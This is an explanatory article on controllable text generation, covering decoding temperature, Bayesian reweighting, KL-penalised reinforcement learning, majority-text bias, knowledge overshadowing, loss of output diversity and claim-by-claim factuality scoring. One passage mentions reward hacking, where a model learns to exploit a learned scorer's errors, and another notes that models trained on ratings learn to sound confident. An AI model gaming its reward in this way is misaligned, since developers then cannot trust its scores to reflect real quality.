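# Controllable text generation: keeping language models factual, coherent and in line with specified cultural values

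## How a language model writes and where it can be controlled

Controllable text generation is a branch of natural language processing that studies how to make a language model produce text with a property chosen in advance, called the control target. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Early research dealt mostly with topic, sentiment and style. Factual accuracy, consistency across a long text and agreement with the values of a particular culture are harder targets, because readers can rarely tell from the wording alone whether a text meets them.

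Any control method also has to keep the text readable. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, illustrates the problem with a request for advice on growing tomatoes. The reply "Tomatoes need sun water good grow" stays on topic but is ungrammatical.

### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes the prompt x and the tokens written so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole reply y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the steps:

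p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) explains that this one procedure produces summaries, translations, answers and computer code, since each is a continuation of a prompt.

Most systems pick the token by sampling, that is, by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature, T, changes the weights. If token i has score sᵢ, its probability is

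exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5 these become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token.

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) showed why the choice of decoding method matters for facts. Asked for the capital of Australia, a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne, Sydney and Perth, so random sampling will sometimes produce the wrong city. Greedy decoding fixes that answer but tends to make longer texts repeat phrases. As a compromise, the paper proposed near-greedy decoding with a penalty on tokens the model had already used. Temperature is a weak control because it changes how often the model picks the top-ranked token but not which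 token ranks first, so it cannot help when the model ranks a falsehood first.

### Why likely text need not be true

Developers train the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the training text as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the sum of −log p over all the tokens in that text. The formula doesn't measure whether a sentence is true, so the model can give a high probability to a false sentence that many people have written, or to a new sentence that closely resembles ones people have written.

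Removing errors from the training text would not stop a model from making false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has learned what dates look like, but not this date, spreads its probability over plausible ones. The paper proves that a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in the easier task of sorting plausible statements into valid and invalid, even if every training sentence is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, for example, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. The bound would not apply to a model that always replied "I don't know", but such a model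 would fit the training text very poorly.

### What counts as meeting the target

The three targets differ in what the output is checked against. Factual accuracy is checked against the world, or in practice against a body of evidence such as Wikipedia. Coherence is checked against the earlier text, such as the prompt, the chapters already written or the previous turns of a conversation. Agreement with cultural values is checked against a named population, usually through its answers to a survey.

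An output can pass one check and fail another. A chatbot that gives the same wrong date ten times is coherent but inaccurate. A novel in which a dead character reappears without explanation is incoherent, even if it contains no false claims about the world. Some errors can be detected without outside evidence. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word in the prompt has only one.

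The cultural check differs from the others because a population holds a range of views, so no single answer is correct. A model is not neutral just because no population was named. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) noted in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that most studies that trained models on human preferences had recruited raters either from the United States alone or from the United States and Southeast Asia. In two of those studies, the raters agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

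Researchers differ on whether to count factual accuracy as a control target. Liang and colleagues defined controllable generation as a dimension "orthogonal to the objective knowledge capabilities" of a model, concerned with how the model conveys information. In sentiment control, their example, the text has to carry the right emotion and factual accuracy need not come first. Separating control from accuracy is reasonable for tone, but Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, defined a constraint as any testable statement about the output and listed factuality among the constraints for dialogue, summarisation and question answering.

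The wider definition has held up better, because a model can have learned a fact and still not state it. Later training can make this worse. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a model trained on their ratings learns to sound sure. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the learned scores used in such training as imperfect proxies for truthfulness. Accuracy therefore has to be asked for, and a medical answer needs more of it than a brainstorming session does. For this reason, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user set the required percentage of correct statements in *Factuality on Demand*.

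### Control as reweighting

Write c for the event that the output meets the target. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution a perfectly controlled model would have:

p(y|x, c) ∝ p(y|x) · p(c|x, y)

The first factor is the original model's probability for the reply. The second is the chance that the reply meets the target. The sign ∝ means that the product of the two is rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1.

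Suppose a user asks whether a grown daughter should take a job abroad against her parents' wishes, and the reply should match the view most people in a chosen country gave in a survey. In this invented example, the model begins with "The decision is hers" with probability 0.8 and "She should settle it with her family first" with probability 0.2. Replies that begin the first way have a 0.1 chance of matching the survey, and those that begin the second way have a 0.9 chance. Reweighting multiplies each opening's probability by its chance of leading to a match, which gives 0.08 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 0.26, gives new probabilities of about 0.31 and 0.69, so the second opening is now more likely. If the model generates the rest of the reply without reweighting, about 65% of replies will match the survey, up from 26%. Getting closer to 100% requires reweighting later tokens too.

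The simplest way to apply the formula is to generate whole replies and discard the ones that fail. In this example, that takes about four replies for each one kept, but it would take about a thousand if only one reply in a thousand passed.

Because reweighting multiplies a reply's original probability by how well it fits the target, a reply that the model gives almost no probability stays unlikely however well it fits. Suppose a reply has a prior probability of one in a million and is certain to meet the target, while every other reply has a 1% chance of meeting it. After reweighting, the first reply's probability is still only about one in ten thousand. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that models give every possible token some positive probability, so any reply is possible in principle, but many correct answers are so unlikely that no practical number of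 samples will find them. If a model has learned almost nothing about a rare fact or a small culture, reweighting can't supply the missing information, which has to come from another source.

### Early methods

The CTRL model of Keskar and colleagues learned p(y|x, c) directly. Every training sequence began with a control code naming its source. Given the prompt "A knife", the model produced a passage with screaming under the code for horror and a four-star product review under the code for reviews. The codes had to exist before training, and they controlled style far better than content. For example, a sample under the Wikipedia code reads like an encyclopedia but credits Pierre-Joseph Proudhon with *The Poverty of Philosophy*, which Karl Marx wrote to criticize Proudhon.

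*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) left the model's weights unchanged and added a small classifier that estimated whether the text had the desired attribute. Before each new token, the method adjusted the model's internal states to raise the classifier's estimate. On their own, these adjustments soon led to nonsense that the classifier still scored highly, so the method also pulled the token probabilities back toward the original ones.

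*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) applies Bayes' rule at each token, multiplying the model's probability by a classifier's. The classifier reads an unfinished text and predicts whether the finished one will meet the target, which allows some planning. In one example, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear", and the system wrote "pretty" before "clear" so that the rhyme fell in the right place. Given 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's couplets, it completed 44% with correct metre, rhyme and sentence ending, compared with 21% for a model retrained for the task and none for the original model. Grammar scores fell from 0.52 to 0.44. The automatic checker passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines, which makes these success rates less reliable.

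All these methods evaluate one text at a time, but a requirement such as "half of the biographies should be about women" concerns the whole collection. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, looked for the distribution that meets such proportions while staying as close as possible to the original model. The solution multiplies the original probability of each text by exp(λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + …), where each φ represents a feature of the text and each λ is a weight tuned to produce the required proportions. Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) report that the method raised the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 36.7%, short of the 50% target. The idea suits cultural values well because they can also be expressed as proportions. If 60% of a population agrees with a statement, the model should agree with it about 60% of the time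 rather than always.

### Where to intervene

There are six places at which one can change what a model writes.

| Place | What changes | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The text from which the model learns | A say in the training |
| Weights | The model itself, through further training | Access to the weights, plus examples or a way to score outputs |
| Prompt | The instructions, examples or documents in x | Only the ability to send text |
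| Internal states | The numbers the network computes while writing | Access to the running network |
| Token choice | The next-token probabilities | Access to those probabilities, usually plus a scorer |
| Revision | The finished draft | A checker, and time for another pass |

New training data or a document in the prompt can supply a fact the model lacks. Adjusting the token probabilities with a classifier mostly changes which of the model's possible outputs are likely. Revising a draft can add missing facts if the checker has its own source of evidence. Otherwise, revision mostly reworks what the model could already produce.

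### Changing the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with replies that meet the target and train the model further on them in the usual way. The model learns whatever the examples have in common, including features the developers didn't mean to teach.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better reply labelled. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, using the original model as the baseline.

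In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scorer may be a program that checks an answer or a second model trained on human preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the program wherever the task allows one, because it gives the same score every time, whereas a learned scorer is an approximation, and the model can learn to exploit its errors, which is called reward hacking.

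Even a perfect reward causes trouble on its own. Korbak and colleagues show that the best strategy is then to put all probability on the highest-scoring text and write nothing else. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model p. The new model q maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

Here E is the average over replies the new model writes, r is the reward, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over those same replies, which is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets the price of departing from the original. The best possible q is

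q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

This is the same reweighting formula, with exp(r/β) in place of the chance of meeting the target. The two are identical when r = β · log p(c|x, y). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the result holds whether the reward comes from people or from a program. Training and token-by-token control are therefore two ways to reach the same distribution, and either can fail because someone specified the wrong target or because the method approximated the right one badly.

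The effect of a given β depends on how often the original model's outputs already pass. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses the case where each output either passes or fails. For 90% of outputs to pass, β should be about 0.23 if the original model passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. As β shrinks toward zero, the ideal result approaches the original model with its failures removed and the remaining outputs in their old proportions, so the acceptable answers that were most likely before training are still the most likely afterward.

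Real networks often cannot represent that ideal, and then a small β can sharply reduce variety. In Dymetman's toy example, nine three-token sequences were valid, but the model could look back only one token. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on three sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. Dropping the penalty does not restore lost variety, though some developers of reasoning models drop it because they consider it too conservative. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves diversity when the original model is capable but hinders training when that model gives valid options too little probability.

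Wu and colleagues measured how far reinforcement learning extends the range of questions a model can solve. They sampled hundreds to thousands of answers per question before and after training, mostly on mathematics and reasoning, with some factual questions. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised success on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but both versions solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. Across all the tests, one trained model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. The models were small, mostly between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. When both methods started from the same model and data, supervised fine-tuning kept or widened the range of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. Reinforcement learning still gave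 better first answers on several tasks.

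## Why majority text pulls outputs away from the target

Reweighting starts from the original model's probabilities, so any bias in them carries over into the controlled output. Much of this bias comes from majority text, meaning the facts, languages and viewpoints that appear most often in the training data. People often call the result "overfitting to the majority", but they use the phrase for four different things. Some arise in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses general text, and others in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow.

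| Meaning | What happens | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict overfitting | The model fits its training text at the cost of accuracy on new text | Errors are rare on the training text and common on new text from the same source |
| Frequency-weighted fitting | The model learns the proportions of the training text correctly | Outputs match the training proportions |
| Competition between associations | A common association suppresses a rarer one that the prompt asked for | Deleting the ignored words from the prompt barely changes the answer |
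| Narrowing during post-training | Later training concentrates probability on answers that were already likely | Outputs are more lopsided than the original model's |

The remedies differ too. More text from the same source reduces strict overfitting, for example, but does nothing about frequency-weighted fitting.

### Fitting the frequencies

Suppose 100 training passages begin with the same words, and 95 of them continue one way and five another. If the model gives the common continuation probability p, its training loss on these passages is

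−95 log p − 5 log(1 − p)

The loss is smallest when 95/p = 5/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.95. This model has not overfitted in the strict sense, because no other value of p would give a lower loss on new passages with the same proportions. Training on a million more such passages would leave p at 0.95.

Decoding can then exaggerate the majority's share. Greedy decoding always picks the common continuation. At temperature 0.5, the common continuation's probability rises from 0.95 to 0.95² / (0.95² + 0.05²), or about 0.997, so the rarer one appears about once in 360 replies instead of once in 20.

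Greedy decoding helps if the five passages it removes are mistakes, but it does harm if they are the only passages from the population whose views the user wants. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) makes the same point about output variety in general. Uniform answers are good when someone asks for the capital of France, but bad when the answers are supposed to represent a range of people.

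*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examines how the frequency of items in pretraining text affects what models write about different cultures. It identifies items, such as foods and clothes, that a model produces for at least 55 of 110 cultures, and proposes that they appear for so many cultures because they are far more frequent in the pretraining text than other items. It also describes another source of error, in which the model takes an item it has memorised for one culture and assigns it to another.

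However, frequency in the training text is a poor predictor of some factual errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested models on choices between two scientists and scored each scientist's fame by page length, page views and external links. The models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple bias toward famous names would produce. Perhaps they had learned enough about famous people to rule them out.

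### What the training text contains

In the position paper *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) blame the narrow cultural outlook of language models largely on training text dominated by English and Western sources, where Christmas appears far more often than Diwali. They add that frequency also affects how software divides text into tokens. In Arabic, some common words with several meanings are split into fragments, which makes them harder for a model to learn.

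A model's origin has some effect on the values it expresses. Plum and colleagues cite a comparison in which Chinese and American models each showed some of their home country's values, although models aimed at Arabic and Chinese speakers have not moved toward those cultures on the map researchers draw from value surveys.

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, measured how much cultural content the training data contains at each stage. They used a language model to label 5.6 million items from public datasets. An item counted as cultural if it involved knowledge about a culture, its social norms, its members' preferences or biases about groups, or if it mentioned things like food and holidays.

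| Dataset | Use | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | Supervised fine-tuning | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Fine-tuning, written by volunteers in many languages | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preference training, also crowdsourced | 50.3% |

The share of cultural content drops sharply right after pretraining, then rises between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, although the paper describes a steady decline through the stages. The Aya and PRISM figures show that post-training data can contain more cultural content.

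A different mix of subjects accounts for a little over half of the fall in cultural share from 65% to 12%. Mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci items, and only 3.4% of the mathematics items are cultural. If every subject in Dolci had kept the cultural share it has in CulturaX, the overall cultural share would have been about 35%. The rest of the fall happens within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for instance, the cultural share falls from 88% to 49%.

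Some of that remaining fall may come from how it was measured. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents in the pretraining data but only the user's side in the post-training data, and a long document is more likely to mention something cultural than a short prompt. Their definition of "cultural" was also broad enough to include a request to translate a line about a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese.

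The cultural labels are uncertain. Human annotators' agreement with one another ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi. Labelling errors probably can't explain the difference between 65% and 12%, but they might explain the difference between 12% and 18%.

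Adding languages brought in more places without raising the overall share of cultural content, and the places were unevenly represented. Brazil accounts for 74% of the located cultural text in Portuguese and Portugal for 11%, followed by the United States, Spain and France, all ahead of Angola and Mozambique. India has the most cultural text of any country in both CulturaX and Dolci, so Western dominance alone does not explain the imbalance. However, the researchers drew 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each of the other languages, so their sample is much more balanced across languages than the corpus it came from.

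To find out whether more cultural data would help, Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 3.35 billion parameters on only the cultural items in a translated version of Dolci. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on a test of social norms, but fell by 0.8 on a test of everyday cultural knowledge and by 5 in mathematics. They then trained the base version of the same model on all the data, with labels for culture, place, subject and task attached to the text, much like CTRL's control codes. Compared with the same training without labels, this raised the social-norms score by 8 points, left mathematics unchanged and lowered the cultural-knowledge score by 1 point.

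The funnel figures describe what goes into a model, so they are only indirect evidence for frequency-weighted fitting. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much cultural text a model needs, or how much of its knowledge from pretraining it later loses.

### When one association suppresses another

When a user asked a Qwen chatbot for a very famous African machine learning researcher, it named Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal. Bengio's name is common in text about machine learning, but training a model to match the frequencies in its text cannot fully explain this answer. The prompt specified an African researcher, and a model that had correctly learned how often names appear in that context would have used those frequencies instead of Bengio's overall frequency.

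The example comes from *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where a frequent association, here between machine learning and Bengio, suppresses a rarer one, and the model ignores part of the request. The paper's decoding method, CoDA, looks for ignored words by masking parts of the prompt and comparing the model's predictions.

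To measure the effect, they built pairs of knowledge sets. Set A contains m statements and set B contains n, with m larger than n. All the statements in a pair share some words. Each also has distinguishing words, a or b, which determine the correct answer, Y_A or Y_B. Overshadowing occurs when a prompt contains b and the model still answers Y_A. Its strength is the relative hallucination rate:

R = p(Y_A | shared words, b) / p(Y_A | shared words, a)

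R is 0 if the model never gives the majority answer to a minority prompt, and 1 if the distinguishing words don't change how often the majority answer appears.

The study varied three quantities:

- Relative popularity, P = m/n, ran from 2:1 to 100:1.
- Relative length, L, is the length of the shared words plus b, divided by the length of b. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", "singer" is one token and the rest are six, so L is 7. One model completed that sentence with Kim Jong Un. In the experiments L ran from 1:1 to 100:1.
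- Model size, S, ran from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary. Random sequences carry no earlier associations, so the researchers could set P and L exactly. They changed one quantity at a time, holding P and L at 5:1 when they were not the one under study. The hallucination rate followed a log-linear law:

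R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The Greek letters and the values with subscript c are constants fitted to the data. Under this law, multiplying the ratio by a given factor always raises R by the same amount, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 raises R as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The law must fail at high ratios, because R cannot rise further once the distinguishing words have no effect on the model.

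They then used the fitted lines to predict errors in models fine-tuned on ordinary English sentences. The tasks covered times, places, gender, negation, logic, arithmetic and altered proverbs. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the observed rate, or about four percentage points when the observed rate was 50%.

These results build on *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which reported the rates but not the law. In Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on invented facts about where events took place, the relative hallucination rate rose from 51% at an imbalance of 10:1 to 74% at 100:1. In Pythia-410M, a much smaller model, it rose from 30% to 60%. On random tokens, Llama-2-7B reached 100% at 100:1.

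The 2024 study also provides the best evidence against strict overfitting as the cause. Increasing weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting that penalises large weights, made hallucinations more frequent. The minority statements were in the training data, so an overfitted model would have memorised them, but these models got them wrong. The study calls this over-generalisation, meaning that the model learns the common pattern so well that it applies it even where an exception holds.

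The 2025 paper's theoretical argument provides weaker support. It derives an upper bound on the model's error on the majority set, which tightens as m and L grow. For example, one term is proportional to 1/√m, so a hundred times as many majority statements make it ten times smaller. This explains why the model learns the majority pattern well, but it does not prove that the model must learn the minority pattern less well as a result.

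Both papers also tested OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its training corpus, Dolma, is public, so the researchers could count mentions in it. When they asked for outstanding male nurses, the model listed soccer players and a woman. Dolma contains 112,177 mentions of female nurses and 5,124 of male ones. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the list included Yann LeCun and Bengio, both men, and the counts were 431 for men and zero for women. A count of zero is as consistent with missing knowledge as with suppressed knowledge. The papers present five such prompts, which is enough to show that the errors occur in a real model but not to test the law.

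The controlled experiments support the idea that associations compete, but under artificial conditions. In the location task, one example has five unrelated events with the answer "Dubai" and one with the answer "Istanbul". Nothing in the descriptions points to either city, so the model can only memorise the exception. Real facts usually come with more clues. P is also unknown for most questions users ask, because nobody can count every phrasing of a real fact. The paper gives the size of the synthetic dataset inconsistently, as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another.

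### Whether larger models do worse

Overshadowing grows with model size, which is the most surprising part of the law. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently and lose rare distinctions in the process.

The 2024 figures for random tokens only modestly support this. Averaged over the four imbalance ratios, the rate was 77% for the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, 78% for the one with 1.4 billion, and 82% for the one with 2.8 billion. The higher averages, around 90%, came from other model families, which differ from Pythia in more than size.

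In newer tests, larger models make fewer factual errors overall, but the improvement depends on the kind of error. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with larger proprietary ones. Failures to recognise a question's subject fell from 55% in the smaller models to 12% in the larger ones, while errors in the details fell by only about a quarter. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked models to write code that could not exist. When the task was theoretically impossible, models of up to 7 billion parameters made up an answer 84% of the time, compared with 32% for models of at least 80 billion. But when the prompt named a plausible software package that did not exist, even the largest models treated it as real 85% of the time on two popular package systems.

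One recent result does point in the same direction as the law. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that larger models make fewer errors at the start of a response, but their accuracy decays faster, in relative terms, as the response goes on. This decay is a different effect from overshadowing, and it persisted when the researchers separated subjects with a Wikipedia page from those without one.

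None of these three studies controlled how often competing facts appeared in training, so they do not refute the size law, but they give reason to doubt that a larger model will be less accurate on minority facts. A larger model may be more prone to overshadowing at a given ratio and still make fewer mistakes because it has learned more of the rare facts.

### Narrowing after pretraining

Preference training can make the majority answer more dominant than it was in the training text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this to the people who rate replies. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and tend to judge easily read text as truer. If raters share this typicality bias, the reward that a model learns from them contains an extra term:

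r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the reply's real usefulness, p is the probability the model assigned to the reply before preference training, and ε is noise. A positive α means raters reward a reply for being typical.

With a KL penalty, the ideal trained model is q ∝ p · exp(r/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

When several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power of p. Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, the power is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, and a continuation with probability 0.95 again rises to 0.997. This time the change is in the weights, so it remains when the user samples at temperature 1.

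The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of replies in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The reply that a pretrained model found more probable tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. A reply's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its typicality relative to the other reply went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

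This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but some of the preference may not be bias. The study matched the pairs only on correctness, and typical replies may also be clearer. The 0.57 estimate also can't go directly into the formula to predict how much a model will narrow, because it is based on the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply.

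The tendency also appears in other preference data. Across four datasets, five pretrained models gave the preferred reply the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time. One of those datasets, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by GPT-4, so the pattern is not limited to human raters.

Narrowing is particularly clear in tasks where the correct proportions are known. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models chose among options that should have come up equally often, but they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts the top option's score exceeded the next one's by more than 14, which makes it over a million times as likely at temperature 1 and still about 1,100 times as likely at temperature 2. The paper traces the problem to post-training for following instructions.

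Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces the variety of a model's outputs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the largest loss comes during supervised fine-tuning in some model families and during preference optimisation in others. It also reports that some models' outputs vary more than the data they should match.

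Differences in post-training data may explain part of the disagreement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed 13 versions of Olmo 3 through three lines of post-training. Two of the lines used the same sequence of methods on different data and lost different amounts of output variety.

Some of what looks like narrowing is a model reproducing the most frequent patterns in a small dataset. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes one such case, in which Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. A developer can replace those stories, whereas a bias shared by most raters would recur in every new set of ratings.

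### Similar answers from different models

Models from different developers should resemble one another if they are trained on similar text and similar ratings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response to a list of numbers and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest score. Within a single model, the average similarity between responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

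*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores overstate the problem. Two replies to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score highly even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared.

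They also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% used the river. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and many rarer images also appeared, such as a glacier and a candle. Metaphors for time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

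Neither study shows why the river is so common. It is an old metaphor, and people might choose it nearly as often, but neither study collected human answers for comparison. Without those, or the same models' answers from before post-training, the results are equally consistent with frequency-weighted fitting and with narrowing. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention shared data sources and training on text that other models wrote as other possibilities.

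The rarer images show that the models can still produce alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking for several answers with their probabilities, instead of just one answer, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the variety the model had before post-training.

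## Measuring factual accuracy and setting a target

To make a model more accurate, developers first need a way to count its errors. A one-line answer is usually either right or wrong, but a biography may contain thirty facts, only some of them correct. Evaluators therefore split it into atomic claims, the smallest statements they can check separately.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Suppose a model writes, "Ada Lovelace, a mathematician born in London in 1815, wrote about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine and died in 1853." A language model splits this into five claims: her profession, her birthplace, her birth year, the subject she wrote about and her year of death. A search retrieves passages about each claim, and a verifier, usually another language model, labels the claim as supported or not. Lovelace died in 1852, so the evidence supports four of the five claims:

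precision = supported claims / all claims = 4/5 = 80%

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) applies this procedure to biographies and checks the claims against Wikipedia. A model's score is the average precision of its biographies, excluding refusals. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) covers a wider range of questions. It extracts only verifiable claims, skipping opinions and advice, and checks them against web search results. Developers have also used it as a training reward.

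Precision depends heavily on the questions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 100 prompts from FActScore and 100 from LongFact, another set of long-answer questions. The same verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, accepted 29% of the model's claims on the first set and 90% on the second.

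### Faithful to a source or true of the world

When a prompt came with a document, Wang and colleagues checked claims against that document instead of search results. The two checks can disagree. If a company report gives the wrong founding date, checking against the report would pass a summary that repeats the error and fail one that corrects it.

The source may also neither support nor contradict a claim. For example, a summary might add that the company's home city lies on a river, which may be true but has no support in the report. Such a claim counts as an error when measuring precision, but a judge that looks only for contradictions would not flag it.

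The same problem affects checks of claims about the world. If a search finds nothing about an obscure person, the verifier will label true claims about that person as unsupported. A model may therefore seem less accurate on rare facts than it is, because people have written less about them.

### Precision and coverage

The one-claim answer "Ada Lovelace was a mathematician" has a precision of 100%. To stop short answers from winning this way, VeriScore combines precision with a measure of how much the answer contains. If S of an answer's n claims have support, and K is a typical number of claims for that kind of question, then

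P = S/n

R = min(1, S/K)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 20, an answer that makes two claims, both supported, gets P = 1 and R = 0.1, so F is 0.18. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 24 gets P = 0.75 and R = 0.9, so F is 0.82.

A model can still raise this score with trivial or irrelevant truths. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures coverage, using a checklist of required and optional points for each question. An answer earns up to 0.8 for the share of required points it covers. If it covers them all, it can earn up to 0.2 more for optional points. Covering four of five required points earns 0.64, while covering all five and one of two optional points earns 0.9. Two language models drafted the checklists and a third merged them, so an answer gets no credit for an important fact that both drafts omitted.

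In their experiments, rewarding one measure lowered the other. When they rewarded Qwen3-4B only for answers in which every sentence had support, the share of such answers rose from 21% to 41%, but coverage fell from 0.46 to 0.33. When they rewarded only coverage, coverage rose to 0.55, but the share of fully supported answers fell to 10%.

### Combining many answers

An error rate can be averaged across answers or calculated from all their claims pooled together, and the two results can differ widely. Suppose one answer makes two claims, one of them false, and another makes 18 claims, all true. Their error rates are 50% and 0%, which average 25%, but pooling the claims gives one error in 20, or 5%. Averaging gives every answer equal weight, which suits someone who wants to know how reliable a typical answer is. Long answers dominate the pooled rate because each claim counts equally. FActScore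 uses the average, while the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues pooled the claims.

That study also reported the share of answers with no errors, a much stricter measure. On LongFact, 90% of Qwen3-4B's claims were correct, but only 38% of its answers were error-free. With about 23 claims per answer, only about 9% of answers would have been error-free if the errors were spread randomly across claims. The errors must therefore have been concentrated in certain answers.

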